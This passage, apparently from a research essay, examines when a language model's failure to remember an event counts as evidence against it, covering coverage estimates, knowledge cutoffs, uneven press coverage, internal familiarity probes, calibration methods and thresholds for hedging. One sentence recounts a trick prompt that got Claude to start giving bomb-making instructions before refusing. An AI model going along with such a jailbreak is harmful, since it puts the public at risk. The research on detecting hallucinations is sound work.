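An apparent memory of the event multiplies the odds that it happened by *c*/*f*. With the same figures, that is about 100 for the landmark, 70 for the record and only 2 for the village incident. If the false-memory rate for village incidents were 5%, higher than their coverage, an apparent memory would count slightly *against* the incident, because the model would "remember" imaginary incidents more often than real ones. Leading questions may well push the false-memory rate above coverage.

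The silence factor should be applied only to a prior that doesn't already reflect the silence. Suppose a developer obtains the prior by making the model choose between "the bridge was moved" and "the bridge was not moved". The low probability it gives to a move will partly reflect the lack of reports in its training data, so multiplying by the silence factor would count that lack twice. A prior taken from a class of cases, such as all large bridges, avoids this problem.

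Sometimes the model has better evidence than a lack of reports. Its training data includes descriptions of traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco from long after October 2016. These are positive evidence that the bridge wasn't moved, even if the model doesn't know how reliably newspapers would report such a move.

### Knowing what one would have remembered

The formula requires a model to know how often it recalls real events and how often it recalls unreal ones. People need the same self-knowledge. Mazor, in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, describes a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. She smells nothing and suspects that the store has none, but then wonders whether her nose is working, so she sniffs a mandarin. Smelling the mandarin makes her more confident that there are no durians, but only because it shows that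 she would have smelled one.

Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he had not, because it was "not something that one would forget". They then had 14 students rate how likely various events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). One event was that a niece who remembered seeing an oriole and a starling, but not a robin, had seen a robin and forgotten it.

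On average, hearing that someone had no memory of an event lowered the students' rating from 1.26 to −0.78. The drop was 3.4 points for memorable things like robins and 0.7 for less memorable ones like wrens. The average rating was −1.46 when the person was an expert on the subject and −0.10 when she was a novice. These results roughly match the formula, in which memorability and expertise both raise *c*.

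Gentner and Collins also tested how people judge someone's expertise without being told about it. They expected students to draw a stronger conclusion from a missing memory when the person could recall five similar things than when she could recall two. Instead, the missing memory lowered the rating by 1.3 points with two similar things and by only 0.6 with five. The experiment may have been a poor test, as Gentner and Collins suspected, because its scenarios never mentioned how much the person knew.

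Counting the related events a model can recall is a sensible way to estimate how well it covers a subject. Before treating a model's failure to recall a meteorite hitting a village as evidence against the impact, we could ask it about floods, fires and festivals that took place there. If it recalls none of them, its failure to recall the meteorite is very weak evidence.

People rely on beliefs about their own memory even when those beliefs are wrong. Mazor describes experiments in which Strack, Förster and Werth (2005) told one group that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and another group the reverse. In a memory test, each group was more likely to call a word new if it was one of the words they had been told were easier to remember. A model that overestimates its coverage of events would make the same error, rejecting real events because it hadn't heard of them.

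### How an event reaches a model

Victoria only has to look at a news site, but a report has to get through more stages to reach a language model. Someone has to publish it, the text has to be in the training data, training has to fix the fact in the model, and a question has to bring it out again. Coverage is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given that the report got through the ones before. Suppose a local paper reports 80% of village incidents, 25% of those reports end up in the training data, the model learns 20% of the facts in them, and a question brings out half of what it learned. Coverage is then

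0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02.

Developers filter the web text they collect, so a text can be online and still be missing from the training data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) builds a test of obscure facts by searching the documents that such filtering would normally discard. It notes that sources on these facts may give different accounts. A model could therefore have learned of an incident from one account and still fail to recognize it in a question based on another.

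The next stage, learning, depends heavily on repetition. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) summarizes earlier research, which found that models' accuracy on questions about a person or thing was strongly correlated with how many training documents mentioned it, and that their memory was reliable only for popular subjects. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains why. Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly for each text it processes. The adjustments for a rare fact are infrequent, and later adjustments for common material often overwrite them. The model can also reduce its average error by predicting a generic continuation instead of the rare name that follows.

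No fixed number of mentions guarantees that a model will learn a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which trained several small models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia, treats the chance of correct recall as a function of how many times the fact has appeared in training. Chance and timing also matter. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with one billion parameters at regular intervals during training. Between tests, the model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared 1 to 10 times and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. So a model, at least a small one, can forget even a fact that appeared often in its training data.

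The largest models seem to have a different problem, which is recalling facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes these facts from ones a model never stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts in the test and nearly as large a share of the rare ones. But among the facts it had stored, it recalled the rare ones much less often than the popular ones when it had to answer without reasoning first. Recall was also harder when a question was phrased differently from the text where the model had learned the fact.

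For these models, then, silence about a rare event often means that they have stored something about it that the question did not bring out. The survey adds that developers encourage models to hedge or decline when asked about obscure subjects. An answer of "I don't know" may reflect that training and be weak evidence of what the model has stored. Newer models and better questions could raise *c* for rare events considerably, so a coverage estimate for one model should not be applied to the next.

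### Where a model's knowledge stops

For a model, Goldberg's condition that enough time must have passed means that the event must have happened well before the knowledge cutoff. For events after the cutoff, *c* is close to zero, so never having heard of one leaves the odds unchanged. The chatbots that denied the January 2026 capture of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, mistakenly treated never having heard of it as evidence against it.

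Even a small chance that an event happened after the training cutoff makes never having heard of it much weaker evidence against it. Suppose an undated claim says that a landmark has been moved, and there is one chance in ten that a real move would have come after the cutoff. If the model had a 0.999 chance of hearing about a move before the cutoff, then coverage, the overall chance that it would have heard of a real move, is 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.9. Never having heard of the move then multiplies the odds that it happened by about a tenth instead of a thousandth.

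A model often has more than one knowledge cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used a statistical method to find the dates at which a model's scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its refusal rate over the same periods rose from 29% to 47% and then to 95%. Grok 4, in contrast, scored about 1.7 until late 2024.

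If we treat the average score as a share of the maximum, Claude Sonnet 4's coverage of news was about 63% in the first period and 47% in the second. These figures are probably too low for the check, because many questions required a detail, such as the score of a tennis match, and a model may have learned that a match took place without learning the score.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drop may mark the end of one stage of training. However, at least 11 models from nine companies had their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same week. Something may have changed in the web data that all the companies used, or the questions may have become harder at that point, in which case coverage may not have fallen at all.

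A model's own idea of its cutoff is a poor guide, as a few of their results show.

| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Drops in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

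All three models gave earlier cutoff dates than their developers did. An earlier date is safer for the check, because the model will ignore some cases where not having heard of an event is good evidence against it, but it won't reject recent events for that reason. Using the developer's date risks rejecting real events. If GPT-OSS-120B's cutoff is taken to be July 2024, its failure to recall an event from early 2024 would count as evidence against the event, although its scores had already fallen from 0.72 to 0.19 by then.

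Pęzik and colleagues also describe how the error can escape notice. The boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. If a model with an earlier training cutoff says he is still alive, its answer is reasonable given its training data, and the model grading the test may score it highly.

### Silence about a claim the model has just made

Victoria heard about the war from a co-worker and compared the story with what she had read. A model checking its own output is in a stranger position, because it has just stated the claim and so cannot be said to have heard nothing. Silence has to mean that no supporting memory turns up when the model is asked separately, with the claim removed from its context and a question that does not suggest it. (When and how to ask while the model is still writing is a separate problem.)

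In the earlier example, a model writing a church's history mentioned a meteorite strike unprompted, and the probability that the strike had happened was about 5%. Suppose someone then asks the model, in a new conversation, what has happened to the church over the years. Suppose also that if the strike was real and the model remembered it, there is a 90% chance the model will mention it again. If the model invented the strike, it is very unlikely to invent the same one twice. If the second answer doesn't mention a meteorite, the odds that the strike happened are therefore multiplied by about 0.1, and the probability falls from 5% to 0.5%.

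The 90% figure is consistent with a coverage of 0.02 for village incidents because it applies only to real events that the model has already written about, which it could hardly have done without a memory of them. If a user had mentioned the meteorite instead, the model's silence would have been almost no evidence against the claim. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence against an obscure claim when the model introduces it than when a user does.

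The advantage disappears if the user asked when the meteorite struck, because an answer to a leading question is weak evidence that the model has a memory of the strike. Failing to find that memory then barely lowers the claim's probability, but that probability was still close to its prior.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption about how often a real memory turns up a second time. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared direct questions with reversed ones to study the "reversal curse", in which a model that learned a fact in one direction fails to recall it in the other. A model that read an article about a meteorite might name the church when asked about the meteorite but leave out the meteorite when asked about the church. If a real memory came up again only half the time, the model's failure to mention the event would roughly halve the 5% instead of cutting it to 0.5%. Asking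 from both directions should help.

Asking a separate question can show whether a model learned a claim or made it up on the spot, but not whether the claim is true, because a model that learned a hoax may repeat it every time.

### Uneven coverage

Bayruns García argues mainly that the inference fails on some subjects because of injustice. In his example, Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, hears a co-worker say that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. Jim rejects this because he thinks the Detroit Free Press would have reported it. The police are doing it, but Jim has not heard because of two failures in how news travels. Black residents are the people most likely to know about the stops, and prejudiced reporters are less likely to believe them. The newspapers most willing to print such stories tend to have less money, fewer staff and poorer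 distribution, so they are less likely to reach Jim.

He also gives historical cases. In the eighteenth century, the Pennsylvania Gazette and similar papers rarely reported European violence against Native Americans, although it made up much of the violence between the two groups. A Philadelphian who concluded from the Gazette's silence that settlers had not attacked a certain village might have been right, but only by luck. Freedom's Journal, a Black-owned newspaper in New York, contested the mainstream press's claims that slaves were contented, but it lasted only from 1827 to 1829.

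A model trained on such archives would have the same gaps. If it doubted an unfamiliar report of an attack on a Native American village as much as an unfamiliar report that a landmark had moved, it would deny real massacres. The same problem applies to places and languages with little text online. A flood that kills 30 people in Bavaria produces far more text than an equally deadly one in rural Chad, and much of the writing about the Chad flood may be in languages that make up a tiny share of the training data. LLMLagBench can't be used to measure this difference, because its questions come from 11 American and British outlets, about half of them from The Independent and the Daily Mail, and each selected story had been reported by ten outlets on average. Pęzik and colleagues plan versions based on regional news, starting with Polish.

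The coverage *c* has to be set separately for each subject, place, language and period. If *c* were 0.02 for rural Chad, never having heard of an event there would lower its odds by only 1 or 2%, so a model using the formula would have no grounds for denying it. This answers the objection as long as the estimate of *c* is right.

But Bayruns García also argues that injustice damages people's sense of how good their coverage is. Jim is wrong about the police partly because he misjudges the Free Press's coverage. Palermos makes a similar point against Goldberg, who he says has not shown that the justification for these beliefs is social, because it depends entirely on whether the hearer has set her own expectations correctly. A model learns what the press reports from the same texts that leave events out, so it will have trouble noticing the gaps. Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*,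 holds that people can gain knowledge from their own ignorance if they know *independently* that they would otherwise have known. A model has to get that independent knowledge from testing.

A developer could compile real events of one kind from court records, disaster registers or local archives, ask the model neutral questions about them, and count how many it recalls. If it recalls 6 of 300, coverage is about 2%. Asking about made-up events of the same kind would give the false-memory rate. The coverage estimate is probably too high, because events that nobody wrote down are missing from both the archives and the training data.

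Tests like this cannot establish the 0.999 in the table. By the 3/n rule, showing that coverage is at least that high would take about 3,000 events without a miss, and fewer than 3,000 famous landmarks have been moved. A developer who found 300 comparable events, all of which the model recalled, could claim a coverage of only 0.99. If the model had never heard of an event, the odds that it happened would then fall by a factor of about 100. That is enough to reject a claim that began at one in a thousand, but the factor is a tenth of what the table suggests.

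## Whether the check can run while the model is writing

The would-have-heard check needs a neutral question, asked in a context that leaves out the model's claim. This is easy to do in an experiment but awkward in a conversation, where a reader is waiting and each sentence affects the next. A signal from inside the model that is quick to compute would help. Researchers have found several, but most measure something other than whether the model has stored information about the event.

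### Familiar names, plausible events and remembered events

When a model writes about an event, it may not recognize the names, the kind of event may be implausible, or the model may have no memory of that particular event. These signals can conflict.

| Claim | Familiar names? | Plausible kind of event? | Memory of the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Bridge stands in Arizona | Yes | No | Yes |
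| The Golden Gate Bridge stands in Egypt | Yes | No | No |
| A pipe burst in the school of a village the model has never read about | No | Yes | No |
| A meteorite struck the church in the same village | No | No | No |

The two bridge claims differ only in the last column, so neither familiarity nor plausibility can tell the true one from the false one.

Each signal also affects a different part of the odds rule. An implausible kind of event has a low prior. An unfamiliar name raises the false-report probability, because a model is more likely to invent things about a village it has never read about. The absence of a memory lowers the odds, but by less when the name is unfamiliar, because coverage is probably low. A system that treated unfamiliar names as a sign that nothing happened would flag the burst pipe and accept the bridge in Egypt.

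### Before the first word

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal activity in Google's Gemma 2 models that tracks whether a name is familiar to the model. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones. The main component for unknown names was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

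These components affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name component in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. In one example, the model first declined to answer a question about a nonexistent basketball player called Wilson Brown, but invented facts about him when they strengthened the known-name component.

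Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit that leads the model to decline for lack of information is active for any question. Recognizing a name switches that circuit off, so Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the components for a known answer, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess. Claude can make the same kind of error without intervention if it recognizes a name but has no other information about the person.

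This mechanism does little to prevent false extraordinary claims about famous things. If it works for bridges as it does for people, a question that assumes the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt would switch off the default refusal, because the bridge is well known.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested a cheaper familiarity signal in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It measures how widely activity is spread over the neurons in one layer after the model has read the question but before it writes anything. If neuron *i* has activity aᵢ, its share pᵢ is aᵢ² divided by the sum of the squares for all neurons. Then

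effective number of active neurons = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

The measure is 4 when four neurons are equally active and close to 1 when one neuron dominates the layer. Activity tends to be more spread out when the name is unfamiliar.

Each model read questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names of each kind in each field. The better of this measure and a similar one could tell a famous name from an invented one 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It told famous names from obscure ones equally well. But it told obscure names from invented ones only 65% to 82% of the time, so it can't be used to decide whether something exists.

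A familiar name also doesn't mean that the answer will be right. Under strict grading, the smallest model got none of the 42 famous athletes right in all five attempts, and the largest got 19. Some answers failed because they ran out of space, but the models also credited real athletes with titles they never won, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

The Polish models hardly used their own familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, they declined to answer twice and hedged once. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. Brzezinka concludes that the difference comes from how developers train the models.

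Whether a model declines also depends on what the user asks. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested 15 kinds of fact about made-up subjects. For some kinds, a single simple formula roughly converts the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. Models invented answers more often for these kinds, and declined more often when the answer depended more on information about the individual subject.

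Predicting whether an answer will be wrong is much harder than recognizing an unknown name. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used 500 trivia questions to train classifiers on the internal activity of seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. Before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the first word of an answer, its classifier distinguished questions the model would get wrong from those it would get right only 63% of the time.

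A check at this stage can examine only the user's question. If the user asks when a meteorite struck the church, the model can first answer a neutral question about what has happened there. But if the user asks for a short history of the church, there is no meteorite claim to check until the model makes one.

### As the words come out

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score each token as the model writes it. The probe takes the list of numbers that represents a token, **h**, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability with a standard S-shaped function σ:

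p = σ(**w** · **h** + b).

Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training examples by searching the web and labeling names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers as supported or unsupported. Each detail gets the highest score of any token in it, because an error may be confined to one part, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002".

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe distinguished unsupported details from supported ones 87% of the time. A version that also made small trained adjustments to the model reached 90%. Semantic entropy, which requires repeated sampling, reached 71%. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activity that the model already produces.

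With the threshold set to flag 10% of supported details, the better probe caught 72% of unsupported ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a detail is false by about 7, and the absence of a flag multiplies the odds that it is true by about 3. These changes in the odds are useful for an ordinary date but would make little difference to an extraordinary claim. In the earlier example, the meteorite strike had a probability of 1 in 556,000 after a model accepted a leading question about it. If the same error rates applied there, the absence of a flag would raise this only to about 1 in 170,000. An answer with 60 correct details would also get about six false flags.

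Probes of this kind may miss extraordinary claims altogether. Obeso and colleagues point out that many errors assert a false relation between real things, which leaves no invented detail to detect. The Golden Gate Bridge, Egypt and October 2016, for example, are all real. The probes sometimes flagged longer phrases and also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which contain no invented names, so they may have picked up a more general sign of error. However, none of the test sets consisted of extraordinary events.

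Another problem is that Obeso and colleagues labeled a detail as hallucinated when Claude found too little information about it. This applies the would-have-heard inference to the web without estimating how much the web covers. In a separate test, the labeling method caught 80.6% of 904 planted errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A probe trained on such labels may learn to treat obscure facts as false, and a test that uses the same labels would score those errors as correct.

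Roy and colleagues are more pessimistic about probes. In the five largest of their seven models, the probabilities that the model gave its own words predicted errors better than probes did. For Qwen2.5-7B, these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones 75% of the time, compared with 67% for the best probe. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 annotated answers, while Roy's team had 500 questions for each model. Obeso and colleagues also found that, on short trivia questions, a measure of word-by-word uncertainty slightly outperformed the simple probe for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes have a clear advantage in long answers, where an unprompted extraordinary claim is most likely to appear.

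The simplest response to a high score is to stop writing and say "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B on a hard set of factual questions. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping at high scores made the remaining answers more accurate, but the model lost about half of its correct answers when hallucinations were reduced meaningfully.

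Another idea is to push the model's internal activity towards the pattern associated with true answers. Roy and colleagues tried this at six strengths in each of seven models, and it corrected no wrong answers. They changed the activity at only one layer and one position, so a more elaborate method might work.

Asking the model to reconsider works better. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a system around Google's Gemma 3 12B in which one probe finds each factual detail and another estimates the probability that the model invented it. If that probability is above 70%, the system asks the model in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct the detail. The system can then put the correction into the answer before the model continues. About 85% of the details it flagged were hallucinations, and it caught 56% of all hallucinations. Of those it caught,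 the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

The full system, which also trained the model and chose the best of 32 possible corrections, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Training accounted for 10 percentage points and the corrections themselves for 13. The other 35 points came from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the model write fewer falsehoods afterwards. Some of this may be because the model became more cautious, since the number of factual details per answer fell from about 64 to 59. Still, this is the best evidence that checking during an answer can reduce hallucinations more than checking at the end.

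### After a sentence or a draft

The end of a sentence is a natural place to stop. Anthropic studied a case where a trick prompt got Claude to start giving instructions for making a bomb. The pressure to stay grammatical and consistent kept Claude going until it finished a sentence, and then it refused. A model that has begun a false sentence may find it similarly hard to stop partway through.

Asking the model whether the sentence is true is a weak check, because models tend to say yes. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, despite having an internal signal that the name was unfamiliar. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B choose the best of 256 corrections by grading each one from 1 to 10. Using probes to choose instead raised the success rate by nearly 15 percentage points.

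Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, attribute much of this overconfidence to *suggestibility*. When a model knows little about a subject, seeing a claim can raise its confidence in that claim. For example, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. This can be partly rational, because someone's mention of a date is some evidence for it. But when a model checks its own output, the date came from the model, so seeing it in the context adds no new evidence.

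To test for suggestibility, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions and added up its confidence in several competing answers to each one. If the model's beliefs were coherent, the total would never exceed 100%. If its confidence also reflected gaps in its knowledge, the total would be lower on questions it got wrong. Many of the questions it got wrong had totals near zero, but others had totals so high that the average was higher than for questions it got right.

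Their method, DINCO, uses these totals to correct the model's confidence:

1. Have the model produce rival claims, such as other birth years.
2. Ask for its confidence in each claim separately. If the model saw all the claims together, it could simply make the numbers add up to 100%.
3. Give less weight to rivals that repeat one another or do not contradict the original claim. A small separate model judges this.
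4. Divide the confidence in the original claim by the weighted total, unless the total is below 100%.
5. Average the result with the share of repeated answers that agree with the original.

With *f* for the confidence in a claim, *c*₀ for the original claim and *w* for the weight of each rival *c*, the fourth step gives

corrected confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ w × f(c)).

If the model gives 60% to 1980, 60% to 1990 and 40% to 1985, the total is 160%, and dividing by that total lowers its confidence in 1980 from 60% to 37.5%.

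DINCO greatly improved calibration. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Asking whether the answer is true | DINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1, hard factual questions | 55 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, claims in biographies | 43 | 8 |

DINCO used ten calls to the model for these results, five for repeated answers and five for rivals. On the trivia questions, it was better calibrated than 100 repeated answers. It works less well without the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Without them, GPT-4.1's average gap was 16 points, and the method told right answers from wrong ones only about 60% of the time, compared with 75% for repeated sampling.

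For an extraordinary claim, DINCO needs rivals that describe different events. If a model writes that a meteorite struck the church in 1871, the obvious rivals are other years, but those all assume that a meteorite struck. Suppose the church roof needed repairs, and the model gives 60% confidence to each of four possible causes: a meteorite, lightning, a storm and a fire. DINCO's fourth step would divide each by the total of 240%, leaving 25%. That is still far too high for a meteorite, because the division ignores how much rarer meteorite strikes are than storms.

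The equal scores are still useful because they suggest that the model has no information favoring a meteorite over a storm, so its assertion has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the prior. DINCO can help estimate how strongly the model's assertion counts as evidence, but the base rate has to come from another source.

Many newer models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and they could review a draft there, which would only make the reader wait longer. But the draft would still be in the model's context, so suggestibility would presumably affect the review. Slocum and colleagues trained a reasoning model on false facts, and it usually kept believing them even when it had the chance to question them. A system could also run probes on the reasoning. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates whether each step introduces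 an error. It reports that adding up the internal activity from all the text so far makes later steps look too similar to classify.

### Searching outside the model

A search can find reports that the model never learned or cannot recall. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's output that also appear word for word in the model's training data. It works only for models whose training data is open to search. A match shows only that someone wrote the words, perhaps in a film summary, and the tool would miss a report worded differently.

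An ideal search of the training data would still be more informative than the model's memory. In the earlier village example, reports of 20% of incidents reached the training data, but the model's coverage was only 2%. A search that found every report in the training data would raise coverage to 20%. Finding nothing would then multiply the odds that the incident happened by about 0.8 instead of 0.98. That is still weak evidence, because reports of most incidents never reached the training data.

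A web search can find more of these reports and news from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its main drawback is cost. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which may need several searches and calls to a model. Prasad and colleagues estimated that having Gemini 2.5 Pro grade corrections with web search during 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000. Using probes cost them about $3,800.

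### Which method detects a missing memory

| Method | What it mainly measures | Extra cost | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity signal | Whether the model recognizes the name | Almost none | Accepting the Golden Gate Bridge's move to Egypt |
| Internal plausibility signal | Whether this kind of event seems possible | Almost none | Flagging London Bridge's move to Arizona |
| Probe for invented details | Whether names, dates and citations have support | Almost none | Missing a false relation between real things |
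| "Is this true?" | Confidence, inflated by suggestion | One short call | Accepting two dates that contradict each other |
| DINCO | Whether the model prefers the claim to its rivals | About ten calls | Accepting a hoax that the model has learned |
| Neutral question in a new context | Whether a memory of the event turns up | One call | Doubting a real event that the model fails to recall |
| Web search | Whether anyone reported the event | Several searches and calls | Doubting a real event that nobody put online |

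Only the neutral question directly tests for a memory of the event. The internal plausibility signal that Lepori and colleagues found concerns kinds of events, and the familiarity studies tested names. Pęzik and colleagues measured memory of events through the models' answers to news questions, but only for events that had happened.

A test for an internal signal of event memory would need pairs of true and false claims that use familiar names and are equally implausible, such as London Bridge's move to Arizona (true) and Tower Bridge's move to Nevada (false). If a probe could tell the true claims from the false ones across many such pairs, including pairs about subjects not in its training data, it might be detecting a memory of the event. If it succeeded only when the names were obscure, it would probably be detecting familiarity.

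### The cheapest sequence that works

The would-have-heard check can run while the model is writing if the event supposedly happened well before the model's knowledge cutoff, someone can ask about the event without hinting at it, and a delay of a second or two is acceptable. The developer also needs to know that the model recalls most events of that kind, unless the model brought up the event unprompted, as it did with the meteorite in the church's history.

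Suppose a user asks for a short history of a lighthouse, and the model writes: "Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1868 and is 31 metres tall. Lightning struck its last keeper, Edwin Marsh, four times. When all of Britain lost electricity for nine days in 1987, Marsh kept the lamp burning by hand." The cheapest workable sequence has four steps:

1. **Read the internal signals.** The lighthouse and its keeper are unfamiliar, so a probe may flag their names, the opening date and the height. It may pass the blackout, because Britain and 1987 are both familiar.
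2. **Pick out the extraordinary claims.** One short call, or the internal plausibility signal, should select the four lightning strikes and the national blackout. The opening date and the height need no base-rate check.
3. **Ask a neutral question about each.** In a new context, the system asks for the largest power cuts in Britain since 1950. The answer will probably include the storm of October 1987, which cut off much of south-east England, but no national blackout. If the blackout had a probability of 1 in 1,000 before this question and the model would recall a real one 99% of the time, its probability is now about 1 in 100,000. The system also asks what the model knows about the lighthouse and its keepers.
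4. **Search only for what is still unsettled.** If the second answer doesn't mention Marsh, the model may have invented him along with the lightning. A single search for Marsh and the lighthouse could then settle several claims at once.

This takes about three short calls and one search. Running DINCO on all six claims in the paragraph would take 60 calls, and a web check with three searches per claim would take 18 searches.

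The average delay can also be small, because the system only has to hold back sentences that contain an extraordinary claim. If one sentence in 200 does and the check takes two seconds, the average delay is a hundredth of a second per sentence. If the system didn't hold back the sentence about the blackout, the model might go on to describe how hospitals coped without power.

Every step after the second depends on finding the right claims. The blackout, like the evacuation of Lyon, is in a subordinate clause, and if the system overlooks it, no later step will catch it.

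## What to do with a claim that looks too unlikely

Once the check has produced a posterior probability, the model can state the claim plainly, state it with a reason for doubt, leave it out, or look it up before deciding. If the claim is a premise of the user's question, the model can challenge it instead of answering. The best choice depends on the probability and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

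### A threshold from two costs

Let *p* be the posterior probability of a claim. Let *F* be the cost of stating it plainly when it is false, and *W* the cost of attaching a warning when it is true. Assume for now that a false claim with a warning does no harm. A plain statement then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and a warning has an expected cost of *pW*, so the plain statement is better when

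p > F / (F + W).

In a pub quiz, if a false answer loses the team a point (*F*) and a needless warning also loses it a point by making it cross out a right answer (*W*), then *F* and *W* are equal and the threshold is 50%. Most quizzes don't deduct points for wrong answers, so the team should still write down a doubtful answer if it has nothing better.

Suppose a user asks whether a certain drug has ever blinded someone after a single dose, and the model writes that it has. If the claim is false and has no warning attached, the user may stop taking a medicine they need. If it is true and the model adds a needless warning, the user may only have to phone a pharmacist. If the first harm is 500 times as bad as the second, the model should leave out the warning only when the claim's probability is above 500/501, or about 99.8%. A claim with a probability of 83% could be stated without a warning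 in the quiz but would need one here.

However, a warning on a true claim can also do harm. If the drug really did blind someone, a doubtful tone might lead the user to ignore a real danger. If that harm raises *W* from 1 to 250, the threshold falls to 67%, and the model should state the same 83% claim plainly. An instruction like "Be careful with medical questions" is therefore too vague to set a threshold, because doubting a real danger can be as careless as inventing one.

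Leaving a claim out and looking it up also have drawbacks. The table lists illustrative ones for the meteorite that a model mentioned, without being asked about it, in a church's history.

| Choice | Cost if the meteorite struck | Cost if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| State it plainly | 0 | 10 |
| State it with a reason for doubt | 1 | 2 |
| Leave it out | 3 | 0 |
| Look it up first | 0.5 | 0.5 |

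Without a search, the model should state the meteorite strike plainly if the probability that it happened is above 89%, express doubt between 50% and 89%, and leave it out below 50%. If a search would always settle the matter, searching is the best choice between 17% and 95%. The earlier calculation gave 5%, so the model should leave the strike out, since nobody asked about it and the history is fine without it.

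If a user asks when a meteorite struck a village, the model can't just leave out the unlikely claim, because the question assumes the strike happened. Hedging about the year would leave that assumption unchallenged. The model should reply that it knows of no such strike and ask where the user read about it. Its training data covers too few village incidents to justify a flat denial, but it covers the Golden Gate Bridge well enough for the model to say outright that nobody has moved the bridge to Egypt.

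### Announcing the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold, which they call a confidence target, into the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. Some university entrance exams in India deduct marks for wrong answers on the same principle.

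They want the target announced because no single model can be best when the penalty is hidden. A bold model scores higher if the penalty is small and a cautious one if it is large. Ideally the penalty would match the real harm of an error, but that harm varies with the problem, the application and the users, so they accept somewhat arbitrary targets for testing. The medical threshold of 99.8% would need a penalty of 500 points. By the 3/n rule, showing that a model met that threshold would take about 1,500 plain assertions without an error.

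Models have not followed such targets well. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Kalai and colleagues later tried them on four frontier models. The models declined more questions as the target rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that declined everything.

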